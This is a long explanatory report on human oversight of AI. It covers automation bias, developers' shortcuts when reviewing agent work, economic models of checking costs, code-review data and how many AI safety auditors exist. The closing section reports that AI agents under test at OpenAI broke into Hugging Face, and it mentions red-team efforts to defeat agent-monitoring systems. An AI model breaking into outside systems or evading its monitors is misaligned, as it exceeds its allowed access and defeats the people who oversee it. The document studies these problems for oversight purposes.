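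O\*NET's "troubleshooting" means finding the causes of operating errors and deciding what to do about them. It is probably a closer match for investigation than sense-making is, because it starts from the fault rather than from what someone has said.

### Two kinds of monitoring

In the forecast for Pearson, monitoring meant assessing how people and organisations perform. O\*NET's *Monitoring* gives examples of the skill at three levels: proofreading and correcting a letter (level 28), monitoring a meeting and revising the agenda so that important topics come up (level 57), and reviewing a company's productivity and planning how to raise it (level 85).

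Proofreading a letter resembles reviewing an agent's finished work. The other two examples, monitoring a meeting and reviewing productivity, are management tasks. Someone monitoring a meeting can follow it at the speed people talk and ask speakers what they meant, and someone reviewing productivity probably has weeks. A developer watching an agent has neither advantage. The tasks at higher levels are also less like oversight. An executive at level 85 might be less likely than anyone else in the company to notice a faulty refund label.

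O\*NET has a separate technical skill, operations monitoring, defined as "watching gauges, dials, or other indicators to make sure a machine is working properly". This looks more like watching an agent, but a gauge has a normal range that someone set in advance, and no gauge shows that an agent has misunderstood a request. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues relied instead on rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One had noticed that after half an hour to an hour the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. These signs may catch an agent that is drifting, but an agent that opened the live payment keys could easily finish in the usual time.

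Unlike a faulty gauge, an AI system can also produce an argument that its wrong answer is right. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons perhaps 10% of the time, and that its confidence didn't indicate when.

The two kinds of monitoring may explain why employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected to need less monitoring, while Bakhshi and colleagues ranked it highly. If the employers were thinking of watching dials, both forecasts could be right, but we would learn little from either about demand for people who can watch an AI agent.

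### Why people watch reliable systems badly

Even people with the right skills find it hard to watch for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and report every double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. The task needed no expertise, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the decline.

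*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two related problems. Complacency means checking an automated system less than one should, especially when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias includes missing problems that the system did not flag and following its wrong advice. The review found both problems among experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training, instructions nor working in a team prevented automation bias.

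The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to enable their overseers to stay aware of automation bias. That awareness may be worth having, but this evidence suggests it is a weak defence. The finding about competing tasks matters even more for workplace overseers, because they normally work under the conditions that produce complacency.

Better AI could make the problem worse. A developer whose agent breaks something every day has good reason to stay alert. If the agent makes one serious mistake in several hundred changes, the developer may spend weeks approving good work before a bad change arrives, and would probably catch a smaller share of the mistakes. The total harm could still fall, because there would be fewer mistakes to miss.

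Much of the older research concerned cockpits, control rooms and other automation far simpler than an AI agent, so the size of these effects today is uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the effects carry over to AI agents and that agents add to them. They cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and that users mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy. They also argue that people in the habit of approving requests quickly don't easily switch to slow reasoning when an unusual one appears.

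Someone who has only been approving steps may also lose track of the state of the work, which is a danger when they have to take over. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop. If the payment agent stops halfway through a change to the refund code, the developer first has to find out which parts it finished.

### How well do people catch AI errors now?

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for oversight. Handover requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to spot bad behaviour and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person and the AI system to do better together than either would alone.

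Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. These results don't measure how often people catch AI errors, and the experiments predate today's agents. But they suggest that an overseer who is weaker than the system at the task can do harm by overriding correct answers. A hospital that assigns a junior doctor to check very accurate software could end up with worse diagnoses than the software alone would give, though the doctor might still be worth having for the rare times the software fails badly.

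Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about how they look for errors in agents' work. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and twelve used agents for work every day, so they were about as well prepared as workplace overseers get. They still relied on shortcuts when reviewing finished work, including trusting passing tests.

Another shortcut was to check the agent's plan and assume the agent had followed it. One developer looked at the plan and the end result and did not care what happened in between. This would catch an agent building the wrong feature, but not the double refund, because "retry if the processor is slow" is a sensible line in a plan and the fault lies in how the agent carried it out.

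Developers also skimmed. One looked over the name and inputs of each piece of code, then compared the agent's summary of its changes with the reasoning it had given along the way. That comparison can reveal inconsistencies, but the agent wrote both texts, so they could agree and still be false.

The most worrying shortcut was trusting the agent in areas the developer didn't know well. One developer used an agent to ship a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer reviewed every line and said the lines "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. The review was thorough by most measures of effort, which shows why a company can't measure oversight by counting the lines its engineers read.

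Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to review in full, though they at first disagreed about whether to see the shortcuts as risky. Mitchell and colleagues cite the same interviews as a sign that future oversight will be worse than it should be. (Samir Passi is an author of both papers.) The two readings are compatible, because a shortcut can be a reasonable use of time on each change and still let a rare, serious fault through. Some developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another sometimes reviewed agents' changes to existing systems more strictly than a person's.

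The interviews can't show how many faults these developers missed, because the developers could describe only the faults they noticed. To measure unaided detection, the share of errors people find without an automated checker, someone has to plant faults and count how many reviewers find. If the payment company hid 20 in its agent's changes over a year and reviewers found 12, the rate would be 60%. The company would also have to consider whether the planted faults were as subtle as real ones. And it would need to count false alarms, because reviewers could catch every fault by rejecting every change.

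### What the forecasts leave out

Checking an output depends heavily on deep knowledge of the subject, which the forecasts measure only crudely. Bakhshi and colleagues did include areas of knowledge, and their model could let the value of one skill or area of knowledge depend on others. Their example is fine arts, which matters a great deal for artists and less in other occupations. Monitoring may likewise be worth a lot to someone with ten years' experience of payments and little to someone with none. A national ranking averages over such combinations. O\*NET's broad categories also can't distinguish an engineer who knows how payment processors handle repeated requests from one who doesn't.

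Overseers also need to know how AI systems fail, because habits learned from checking people's work can mislead them. A human programmer who forgot to keep the refund label constant might well make other beginner's mistakes nearby, which would alert a reviewer. An agent may surround the same fault with tidy, well-commented code. Mitchell and colleagues add that when several agents work together, one may fail to pass on information that another needs. Each agent's work could then look fine on its own.

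The forecasts also give little attention to statistical judgement, though overseers constantly have to draw conclusions from samples. Suppose one in every hundred changes by the payment agent contains a serious fault. The team lead carefully examines 50 randomly chosen changes, finds nothing wrong and decides to trust the agent. But an agent with that fault rate would produce 50 clean changes about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), so the result is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. The lead would need about 300 clean changes in a row to rule out a fault rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

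A similar problem arises when people use one AI system to check another. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. If they fail on the same questions and in the same way, both will be wrong on 10%, and the second agent's agreement adds no information. Agents trained on similar data could well share many errors. The developer needs to know how much the errors overlap, but can't learn that from two matching answers.

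Time and authority are also missing from the forecast skills, understandably, since they aren't skills. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another team had set up their agent and probably chosen its model too. More training would not give that developer control over the setup or the choice of model. The omission matters when policymakers use a skills forecast to judge whether oversight will work, because a company can hire excellent reviewers without giving them the power to delay a release.

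### Can oversight be taught as a skill of its own?

If oversight is a general skill, schools and employers could train large numbers of overseers fairly quickly and move them between fields. If it comes mostly from knowing a field well, a country can't produce competent overseers of medical AI much faster than it produces experienced doctors.

There is a reasonable case for the general view. Several useful habits require no knowledge of payments, such as asking who wrote the tests, comparing an agent's summary with the log, and working out how large a sample to check. Bardak describes efforts to make AI literacy a skill that can be taught and measured, from primary school to adult training. It would cover how AI systems work, how to interpret and assess their outputs, and their ethical and social effects. O\*NET also classes quality control analysis and systems evaluation as transferable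 between jobs.

But a reviewer could have all of these habits and still not know that the refund label has to stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people need robust knowledge of a field before they can take over from a failing system in a changing situation. They also note that experts rely too much on AI in areas slightly outside their expertise. The developer who shipped the Go feature, for example, could program and was willing to read every line, and lacked only experience with the language. But this is a single case, and by the developer's account the feature worked.

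Bardak partly agrees with both camps, wanting general AI literacy for everyone but holding that people can't oversee AI without strong expertise in the area concerned. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither expertise nor training prevented automation bias, which counts against relying on senior staff alone and against giving everyone else a short course.

The disagreement seems smaller once we separate the tasks. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses, while a clinical safety officer watches for gradual changes in the software's performance. The radiologist's job depends on years of reading scans. The safety officer doesn't need to know how to read a scan to notice that the software has flagged twice as many patients since the hospital changed scanners, but would need the radiologist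 to find out whether the extra flags are wrong.

Domain expertise is probably essential for judging individual outputs, while general training probably helps more with designing tests, spotting patterns and investigating failures. A direct experiment would provide much stronger evidence. Researchers could give the same faulty refund code to payments engineers without AI training, AI testers who have never worked in payments, and people with both backgrounds, then count the real faults and false alarms each group reports. If the testers did nearly as well as the engineers, the case for training overseers from scratch would be much stronger.

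### How the design of the job affects performance

The same person can be a good or a bad overseer depending on how an employer arranges the work, including whether the overseer also uses the system. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also judging whether each step is accurate and safe. Parasuraman and Manzey associate this kind of divided attention with complacency. The payment company reduces the problem by having a second engineer review the change, which takes up that engineer's time. The review may add little if the second engineer has their own deadline and an agent running in another window.

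Employers can also reduce the number of decisions overseers make. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding deliberate friction at important points, rotating overseers to protect their attention, and training them to recognise fatigue. The payment team might let its agent read ordinary files freely but require a typed reason before it opens anything containing live keys. The developer might then review two important requests a day instead of forty mostly routine ones. This relies on the team lead sorting requests correctly, since nobody will review a dangerous action that the lead has allowed to run automatically.

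If people tend to agree with an AI decision they have already seen, radiologists could record their own reading before seeing the software's. That should make the check more independent, but it would use up most of the time the hospital hoped to save. A hospital might reasonably do this only for a random sample of scans, or for the conditions where a missed diagnosis does the most harm.

Delegating work in small pieces limits how much a reviewer has to understand at once. Dhanorkar and colleagues call for research on longer and more complex tasks than those the developers in their study delegated. A company that hands its agent a week's work in one go shouldn't expect its reviewers to do as well as these developers did.

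Faas and colleagues add that overseers need a job that keeps them interested. They draw on a model of good work whose five elements are stimulation, mastery, autonomy, contact with other people, and tolerable demands. Their workshop participants, who checked an AI system's grading of student answers, wanted a clear role, some insight into how the system reached its grades, a way to contribute meaningfully, and a chance to talk to other overseers. These conditions plausibly help people stay attentive, but the workshops did not measure whether they help people catch more errors.

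Work that people enjoy may not be effective. Some participants liked concentrating on answers that were easy and pleasant to grade, but there is no particular reason to expect the AI's mistakes to be among them. Others concentrated on borderline cases, where a small error could change a student's result. An employer who wants both motivation and accuracy would probably have to steer people towards borderline cases, then plant some wrong grades to test whether this works.

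## How much human checking does AI output create?

AI output needs more checking than organisations have so far chosen to do, though probably much less than its volume suggests. At one software company, where developers roughly doubled their output with AI, the share of code changes that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell by almost half, but the company saw no jump in the changes it had to undo. The number of overseers needed depends on whether the company was lucky, its automated checks were good, or much of the old reviewing was never necessary.

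### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that people's capacity to check will limit how much anyone gains from AI. Their argument starts from two costs. They rank tasks from the easiest to automate to the hardest and give each a position i between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of their model, the cost of automating task i is

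A = i / K

where K stands for computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. If K doubles, every task costs half as much to automate.

The cost of having a person verify the result is

H = w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long the truth about the output takes to emerge, and S is the expert's experience. Some programming errors come to light within milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to fail. Catalini, Hui and Wu count the whole wait as a cost, even if the review itself takes an hour, because whoever signs off remains responsible until the truth comes out. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how things will turn out. But experts also charge more. If a reviewer with twice the experience earns three times the wage, verification costs 50% more.

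A firm automates a task when that costs less than having a person do it. It pays for human checking only when the checking costs less than the most it will spend on verifying that task. If only the first condition holds, the firm has a reason to automate the task and use the output unchecked. Computing power can grow quickly, but the hours people have available can't. Experience takes years to build, and may shrink if juniors no longer do the work that teaches it. So more and more tasks should end up automated and unchecked.

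The two thresholds divide work into four kinds:

| Kind of work | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | Writing a short piece of code |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | Drafting a corporate strategy |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit zone | No | No | Judging whether a rival government will keep a promise |

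The code and strategy examples follow the economists' discussion, while the other two are only illustrations. An AI system can write a persuasive five-year strategy in minutes, but nobody will know for years whether it was any good. The economists also think people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code because they could check these in seconds.

Catalini, Hui and Wu define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks AI can do cheaply minus the share people can affordably check. The gap is only a rough guide to how much AI work goes unchecked. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, AI can do 60 cheaply and people can affordably check 50, with 35 on both lists. The gap is 10 tasks, but 25 of the automated tasks go unchecked, because AI can't yet do 15 of the checkable tasks cheaply. The economists note this distinction themselves.

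This is a theoretical model, not a measurement. MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) says Catalini found that AI can produce complex work at almost no cost while biology fixes the time a person needs to check it, but in the model these are closer to assumptions. The conclusion that AI will eventually do every task cheaply also follows from the setup, which spreads tasks evenly between 0 and 1, so that doubling K doubles the share that is cheap to automate until no tasks remain.

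Biology also only partly determines how much work gets checked. Better logs and tests shorten t, as the economists point out, and firms will raise B if courts or insurers make them pay for failures. The model helps identify what the amount of unchecked work depends on, but it can't be used to estimate that amount.

### When volume doubles

Gan offers a formula that is easier to compare with evidence. The share of outputs that an organisation can check is

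φ = min{1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG)}

where:

- φ is the share of outputs checked;
- m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume;
- V is the human checking capacity available, for example in hours;
- κ is the human capacity that the rest of the checking takes for each output;
- G is the number of outputs.

The "min" stops the share from going above 100%. If machines do 20% of the checking and people can cover half of the rest, φ is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the number of outputs then doubles and nothing else changes, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and φ falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%.

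The number of unchecked outputs grows faster than the percentage. When the team doubles its output from 100 to 200 a week, it checks 80 instead of 60, so the number left unchecked triples from 40 to 120. To get back to checking 60%, the team could double its reviewers' hours or halve the time each check takes. It could also raise the mechanical share from 20% to about 47%, and if machines could do all the checking, more output wouldn't add to the unchecked work.

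Gan intends the formula to describe the immediate effect of a rise in volume, before an organisation has time to hire or train anyone. The formula leaves out how often the outputs are wrong and which ones reviewers check. A team that checks the most dangerous 40% of outputs could be safer than one that checks a random 60%.

### Peer review at a machine-learning conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes every submission it reviews along with the reviews, so Gan could count both. Reviewed submissions rose more than twelvefold, from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. Reviews rose almost sixteenfold, from 4,764 to 75,859. Each paper had about three reviews in 2019 and has had about four since 2021.

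The average review grew from 404 words in 2019 to 507 in 2022, then shrank to 425 in 2024 and was 439 in 2026. Because each paper now gets an extra review, the total per paper still rose from about 1,200 words in 2019 to about 1,700 in 2026. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. Nearly all of that drop came by the 2023 conference, whose reviewers did most of their work before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

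These figures count against the idea that checking can't keep up with volume. But ICLR has an advantage that most employers lack, because every paper comes with authors who can review other papers, so V in the formula rises along with G. From 2025, the conference required each submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. When an agent writes a hundred changes to a payment service, the number of engineers who can check them doesn't increase. ICLR's advantage would shrink if AI let each author submit many more papers.

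Word counts and confidence ratings also show little about whether reviewers caught the mistakes. Gan found that the correlation between papers' review scores and their later citations was about 0.55 for papers from 2019 to 2023 and just under 0.4 for papers from 2024 and 2025. The recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so the two figures aren't really comparable, and the drop may not mean that reviewers have become worse at spotting good work.

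Gan does not present the case as a causal test. The growth in submissions overlapped with the new reviewing rule and with an experiment that gave reviewers feedback from a language model. The safest conclusion is that an institution can increase the amount of checking more than tenfold in seven years if it can require the people who produce the work to serve as reviewers, though nobody yet knows what happened to the quality of the checking.

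### Code review at a company that doubled its output

A software company provides a closer parallel to workplace oversight. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that normally need a colleague's approval. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

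The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among developers active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of this increase. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI use had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

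Because more people were also writing code, the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer, which the researchers call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all changes. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

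If we apply those shares to the growth in volume, then for every 100 changes the company used to make, the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that people reviewed also rose, from roughly 89 to 211, so a manager who counted only reviews would have seen a big improvement and missed the ninefold increase in unreviewed changes.

The substantive reviews fit Gan's formula surprisingly well. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of changes, then with 1.5 times as many reviewers and 3.1 times as many changes, the share of changes with comments would have fallen from 39% to about 19%, close to the actual 21%. The reviewers handled the extra load mostly by approving more changes without comment.

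But the median reviewer commented on only about three changes a month, both before and after the surge. People can surely do more careful reviews than that, especially if AI is writing much of their code, so human capacity is unlikely to have set this limit. The company's target counted merged changes and not reviews, so developers had an incentive to spend the time they saved on producing more. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. If incentives were the main cause of the shortage at this company, a manager could fix much of it without finding new experts.

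### Did less review do any harm?

The available evidence shows no sudden damage from AI-written code. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and that developers did not undo a larger share of work after they started using AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

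The researchers say these measures are coarse. Counting reverted changes misses faults that nobody has noticed, such as the double refund in the payment example, which would stay hidden until a payment processor ran slowly. The company may also have given AI the safer changes. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the fall in written comments may overstate the fall in attention.

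The old reviews may also have caught few faults. Even before the surge, reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment, and if those approvals were mostly a formality, losing some of them would do little harm. The data don't show whether this is the case or whether faults are building up unseen. The company could find out by having its best engineers carefully review a random sample of the past year's unreviewed changes.

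Results from this one company can't be assumed to hold elsewhere, because its conditions were unusually favourable to AI. It paid for AI coding tools without limits and had many new code repositories (the stores that hold each project's code), where AI raised output most. A bank with twenty-year-old software might see a smaller increase in output and so less pressure on its reviewers, though each review might take longer.

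Data from other organisations point in the same direction but less strongly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development at 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and this rate held steady after AI agents arrived. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor rather than by change, which suggests that a fairly small number of prolific people account for it.

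The review rate was far lower, below 30%, for a group the study calls fleet operators, whose work shows the strongest signs of automation. Part of the difference seems to predate agents, since only about half of this group's changes had a human review in early 2024. Still, the fall from half to less than a third is worrying because some of this code goes into building AI systems. If heavy users of agents become common, the average review rate could drop quickly even if everyone else's rate stays the same.

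Handing reviews to AI doesn't remove the load either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study based on a survey and interviews, 89% of developers reported checking whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid, which is human work that didn't exist before. But 79% used AI to understand a change or guide their review, which could reduce κ, the effort each check takes. The study found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume. Its interviews suggest that teams may turn to AI review because they already have too much to read, so simply comparing teams with and without it would be misleading.

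### How much of the output needs a person?

A lot of AI output may not need human review, although all these figures count unreviewed work as a shortfall. Machines can test some of it more reliably than people can. If an AI system writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, a small program can check every step, even across millions of proofs. Catalini, Hui and Wu use proofs as an example of easy verification, and argue that people don't need to understand how an agent works if they can verify what it produced.

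This holds when someone has correctly stated what counts as a right answer and the test doesn't depend on whoever produced the work. A formal proof may prove a slightly different theorem from the one people wanted. The payment agent's tests met neither condition, since the agent wrote them and they assumed a processor that always responds immediately. Testing the product also misses harmful actions that leave no trace in it.

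Organisations don't always run the tests they could, either. By Gan's classification, about 52% of ICLR submissions rest on benchmark results that someone could in principle check by re-running the code. The conference doesn't re-run the code, so reviewers have to read those papers, just as they read the 12% that rest on proofs. In the formula, m is therefore close to zero for ICLR, although it could be much higher.

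Checking is also often easier than producing. It takes a while to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. Suppose a report takes four hours to write and one to check. If AI does the writing, a person who used to finish one report in five hours can check five in that time. Output could rise fivefold before anyone had to skip a check, if the writers become checkers and are good at it. By this estimate, the software company could have handled its 3.1-fold increase without leaving so many changes unreviewed.

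The advantage disappears when the likely error is an omission. A reviewer can quickly confirm that the ten studies in an AI-written summary exist, but to find out whether it left out the most important one, they may have to search the literature themselves. A similar problem arises with code that works alone but breaks a rule recorded elsewhere in the system. In these cases the reviewer has to redo much of the work, and reviewing five reports might take closer to twenty hours than five.

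Sampling is more promising than the two economic models imply, because a good random sample provides information about outputs that nobody has read. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect sampling to become inevitable as volume grows, but they treat it as a fall in the share of work that people verify, and Gan's formula also leaves out what a sample reveals about the rest. To estimate a fault rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, reviewers need to examine about 450 outputs, and that number is nearly the same whether the AI system produced ten thousand outputs or a million. The volume of a large stream of similar outputs, such as product descriptions or labels on customer emails, could therefore grow a hundredfold with hardly any extra checking.

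Checking a sample shows how common faults are but leaves most of them in place. If reviewers read one change in ten at random, the double refund has at least a 90% chance of going live. Sampling works well when single faults do little harm and the organisation can go back and correct a whole batch, as with product descriptions. When one fault can do serious harm, as with refunds, reviewers need to choose what they read, for example every change that touches payments. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Choosing well requires someone who knows which changes are risky, so a company may end up needing fewer but more skilled reviewers.

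Some output isn't worth checking. A check pays for itself if the chance of a serious fault, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer finds it and by the loss it would cause, is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose a review costs $50, the chance of a serious fault is 1%, and the reviewer would find it 60% of the time. For an internal memo in which a fault would cost $1,000, the check is worth $6, so the company should skip it. For refund code in which a fault would cost $100,000, the check is worth $600.

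This reasoning fails when other people bear the loss. Suppose the fault would expose customers' card details, and customers would bear 95% of the $100,000 loss. The check is still worth $600 to everyone together but only $30 to the company, so the company would save money by skipping it. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore want liability rules and insurance that make firms pay for the harm unchecked output does. Without such measures, the amount of checking companies pay for is a poor guide to how much is needed.

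The stakes can also rise after someone decides not to check. A developer can sensibly let an agent write a prototype without review, but if a customer likes the prototype and the company puts it into service, unreviewed code will be handling real money.

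## How many specialists can oversee frontier AI models?

The world probably has enough technically trained safety researchers to staff the outside checks that lawmakers and AI companies have promised so far. But most of them do other work, and some are employed by the companies that need checking. METR, a nonprofit that is the best-known independent tester of frontier models, has only about 35 staff.

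### Counting the specialists

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate adds up staff at each organisation, but the share of them working on safety was, by the author's own account, a guess. One reader replied that the total was probably far too low.

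Other estimates differ widely. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, an unsigned wiki, points out that the analysis tracks organisations that explicitly brand themselves as AI safety. It cites an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the big developers and in universities. The film *The AI Doc* puts the number of people focused specifically on AI safety at fewer than 200, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Most of the difference probably comes from who each source counts as working on safety.

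None of these figures is for specialist overseers alone. Many of the 600 study how models work inside or how to train them better, and may never test a model before its release. The count could also exclude security engineers who monitor AI agents all day at a developer but aren't on its safety team. A few hundred specialist overseers worldwide seems a reasonable guess, but it is too uncertain to base a training programme on.

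METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and 30 by the spring of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives the latest figure, about 35. METR's staff has grown roughly 25% a year, about as fast as technical safety research as a whole.

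It is less clear how many people test models for governments. The main public bodies are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU's AI Office. On the podcast episode *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun discuss $10 million in funding for CAISI. If CAISI spent all of it on salaries of $250,000 to $450,000, the range in a METR job advertisement, it could employ 22 to 40 people and would have nothing left for computing. Government salaries are lower, so CAISI could hire more people, though it might not attract the same ones. METR has a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, so public and independent capacity partly overlap.

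### What one investigation took

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Three people from outside OpenAI investigated the incident and published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another independent group, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

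They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about five working weeks to get through the messages. The transcripts were much longer, often many millions of tokens each (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). Even at an average of one million tokens, they would contain about a billion words, which would take one person around 36 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute.

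So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents used free credits worth about $400,000, roughly a year's salary for a senior researcher at METR. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to understand and spot-check. An agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI.

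The work left to people took a lot of skill. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked them against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They also questioned how OpenAI had put together the first set of transcripts, and the gaps they noted in their second report led OpenAI to provide a fuller set. A less experienced team might have analysed the first set thoroughly without asking what it left out.

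Even so, this investigation was limited, and did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned fixes or a later break-in to its systems. METR has said that a full investigation, including finding which parts of a model's training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Smaller jobs can also take weeks. METR's list of published work (2026) includes a three-week attempt by one employee to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both attempts revealed new weaknesses. Between March and early November 2026, the list includes eight reviews, evaluations and stress tests of individual companies, six at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. METR also assessed risks at Google and Meta during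 the year, but its coverage of the industry is uneven.

### Where new specialists come from

Fellowships, which typically offer a few months of supervised research, are the main organised route into the field. Many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, by one informal estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026, about twice as many people as were in the entire field in the 2025 count. If every fellow became a competent overseer and found a job, the shortage would end within about a year.

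Each fellowship probably won't add one more person to oversee frontier models, because some people complete more than one fellowship, and others go back to a degree or take a job at a developer. The programmes also mainly train researchers. A fellow might spend the whole period studying how a model represents facts, which is useful but gives little practice in judging whether a company's safety case is sound.

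There is no standard qualification for testing frontier models, so it's hard to say how long it takes to become competent. Anthropic (2023) told the US government that at least some auditors would need deep experience in machine learning. But the field is too young for anyone to have decades of practice. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 after three years there, and was 26 when TIME profiled her. The METR researchers TIME met were also in their twenties. A talented person can apparently become useful after several years of relevant research.

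Training that takes several years is still too slow to meet some of the new demand. Someone who begins a five-year doctorate now will finish in 2031, three years after Illinois starts to require audits, so the first auditors will have to be people who already have most of the training.

### Who now needs outside evaluators

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Its law, SB 315, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). From January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law and to assess its internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have demonstrated competence,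 including technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The developer must also hand over unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Some of this is ordinary compliance work. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), the law requires developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and describe their catastrophic-risk assessments. A careful accountant or lawyer could check whether a company filed its incident reports, but judging whether its risk assessment missed an obvious danger takes someone who knows how models fail. An audit team therefore needs both kinds of people, and the first kind should be much easier to find.

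California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors, which would make auditors easier to find and compare but wouldn't train new ones.

The developers themselves created more immediate demand. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk evaluators. They can't see customer data, legally protected conversations with lawyers or, usually, the models' architecture, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic is also working with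 Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture.

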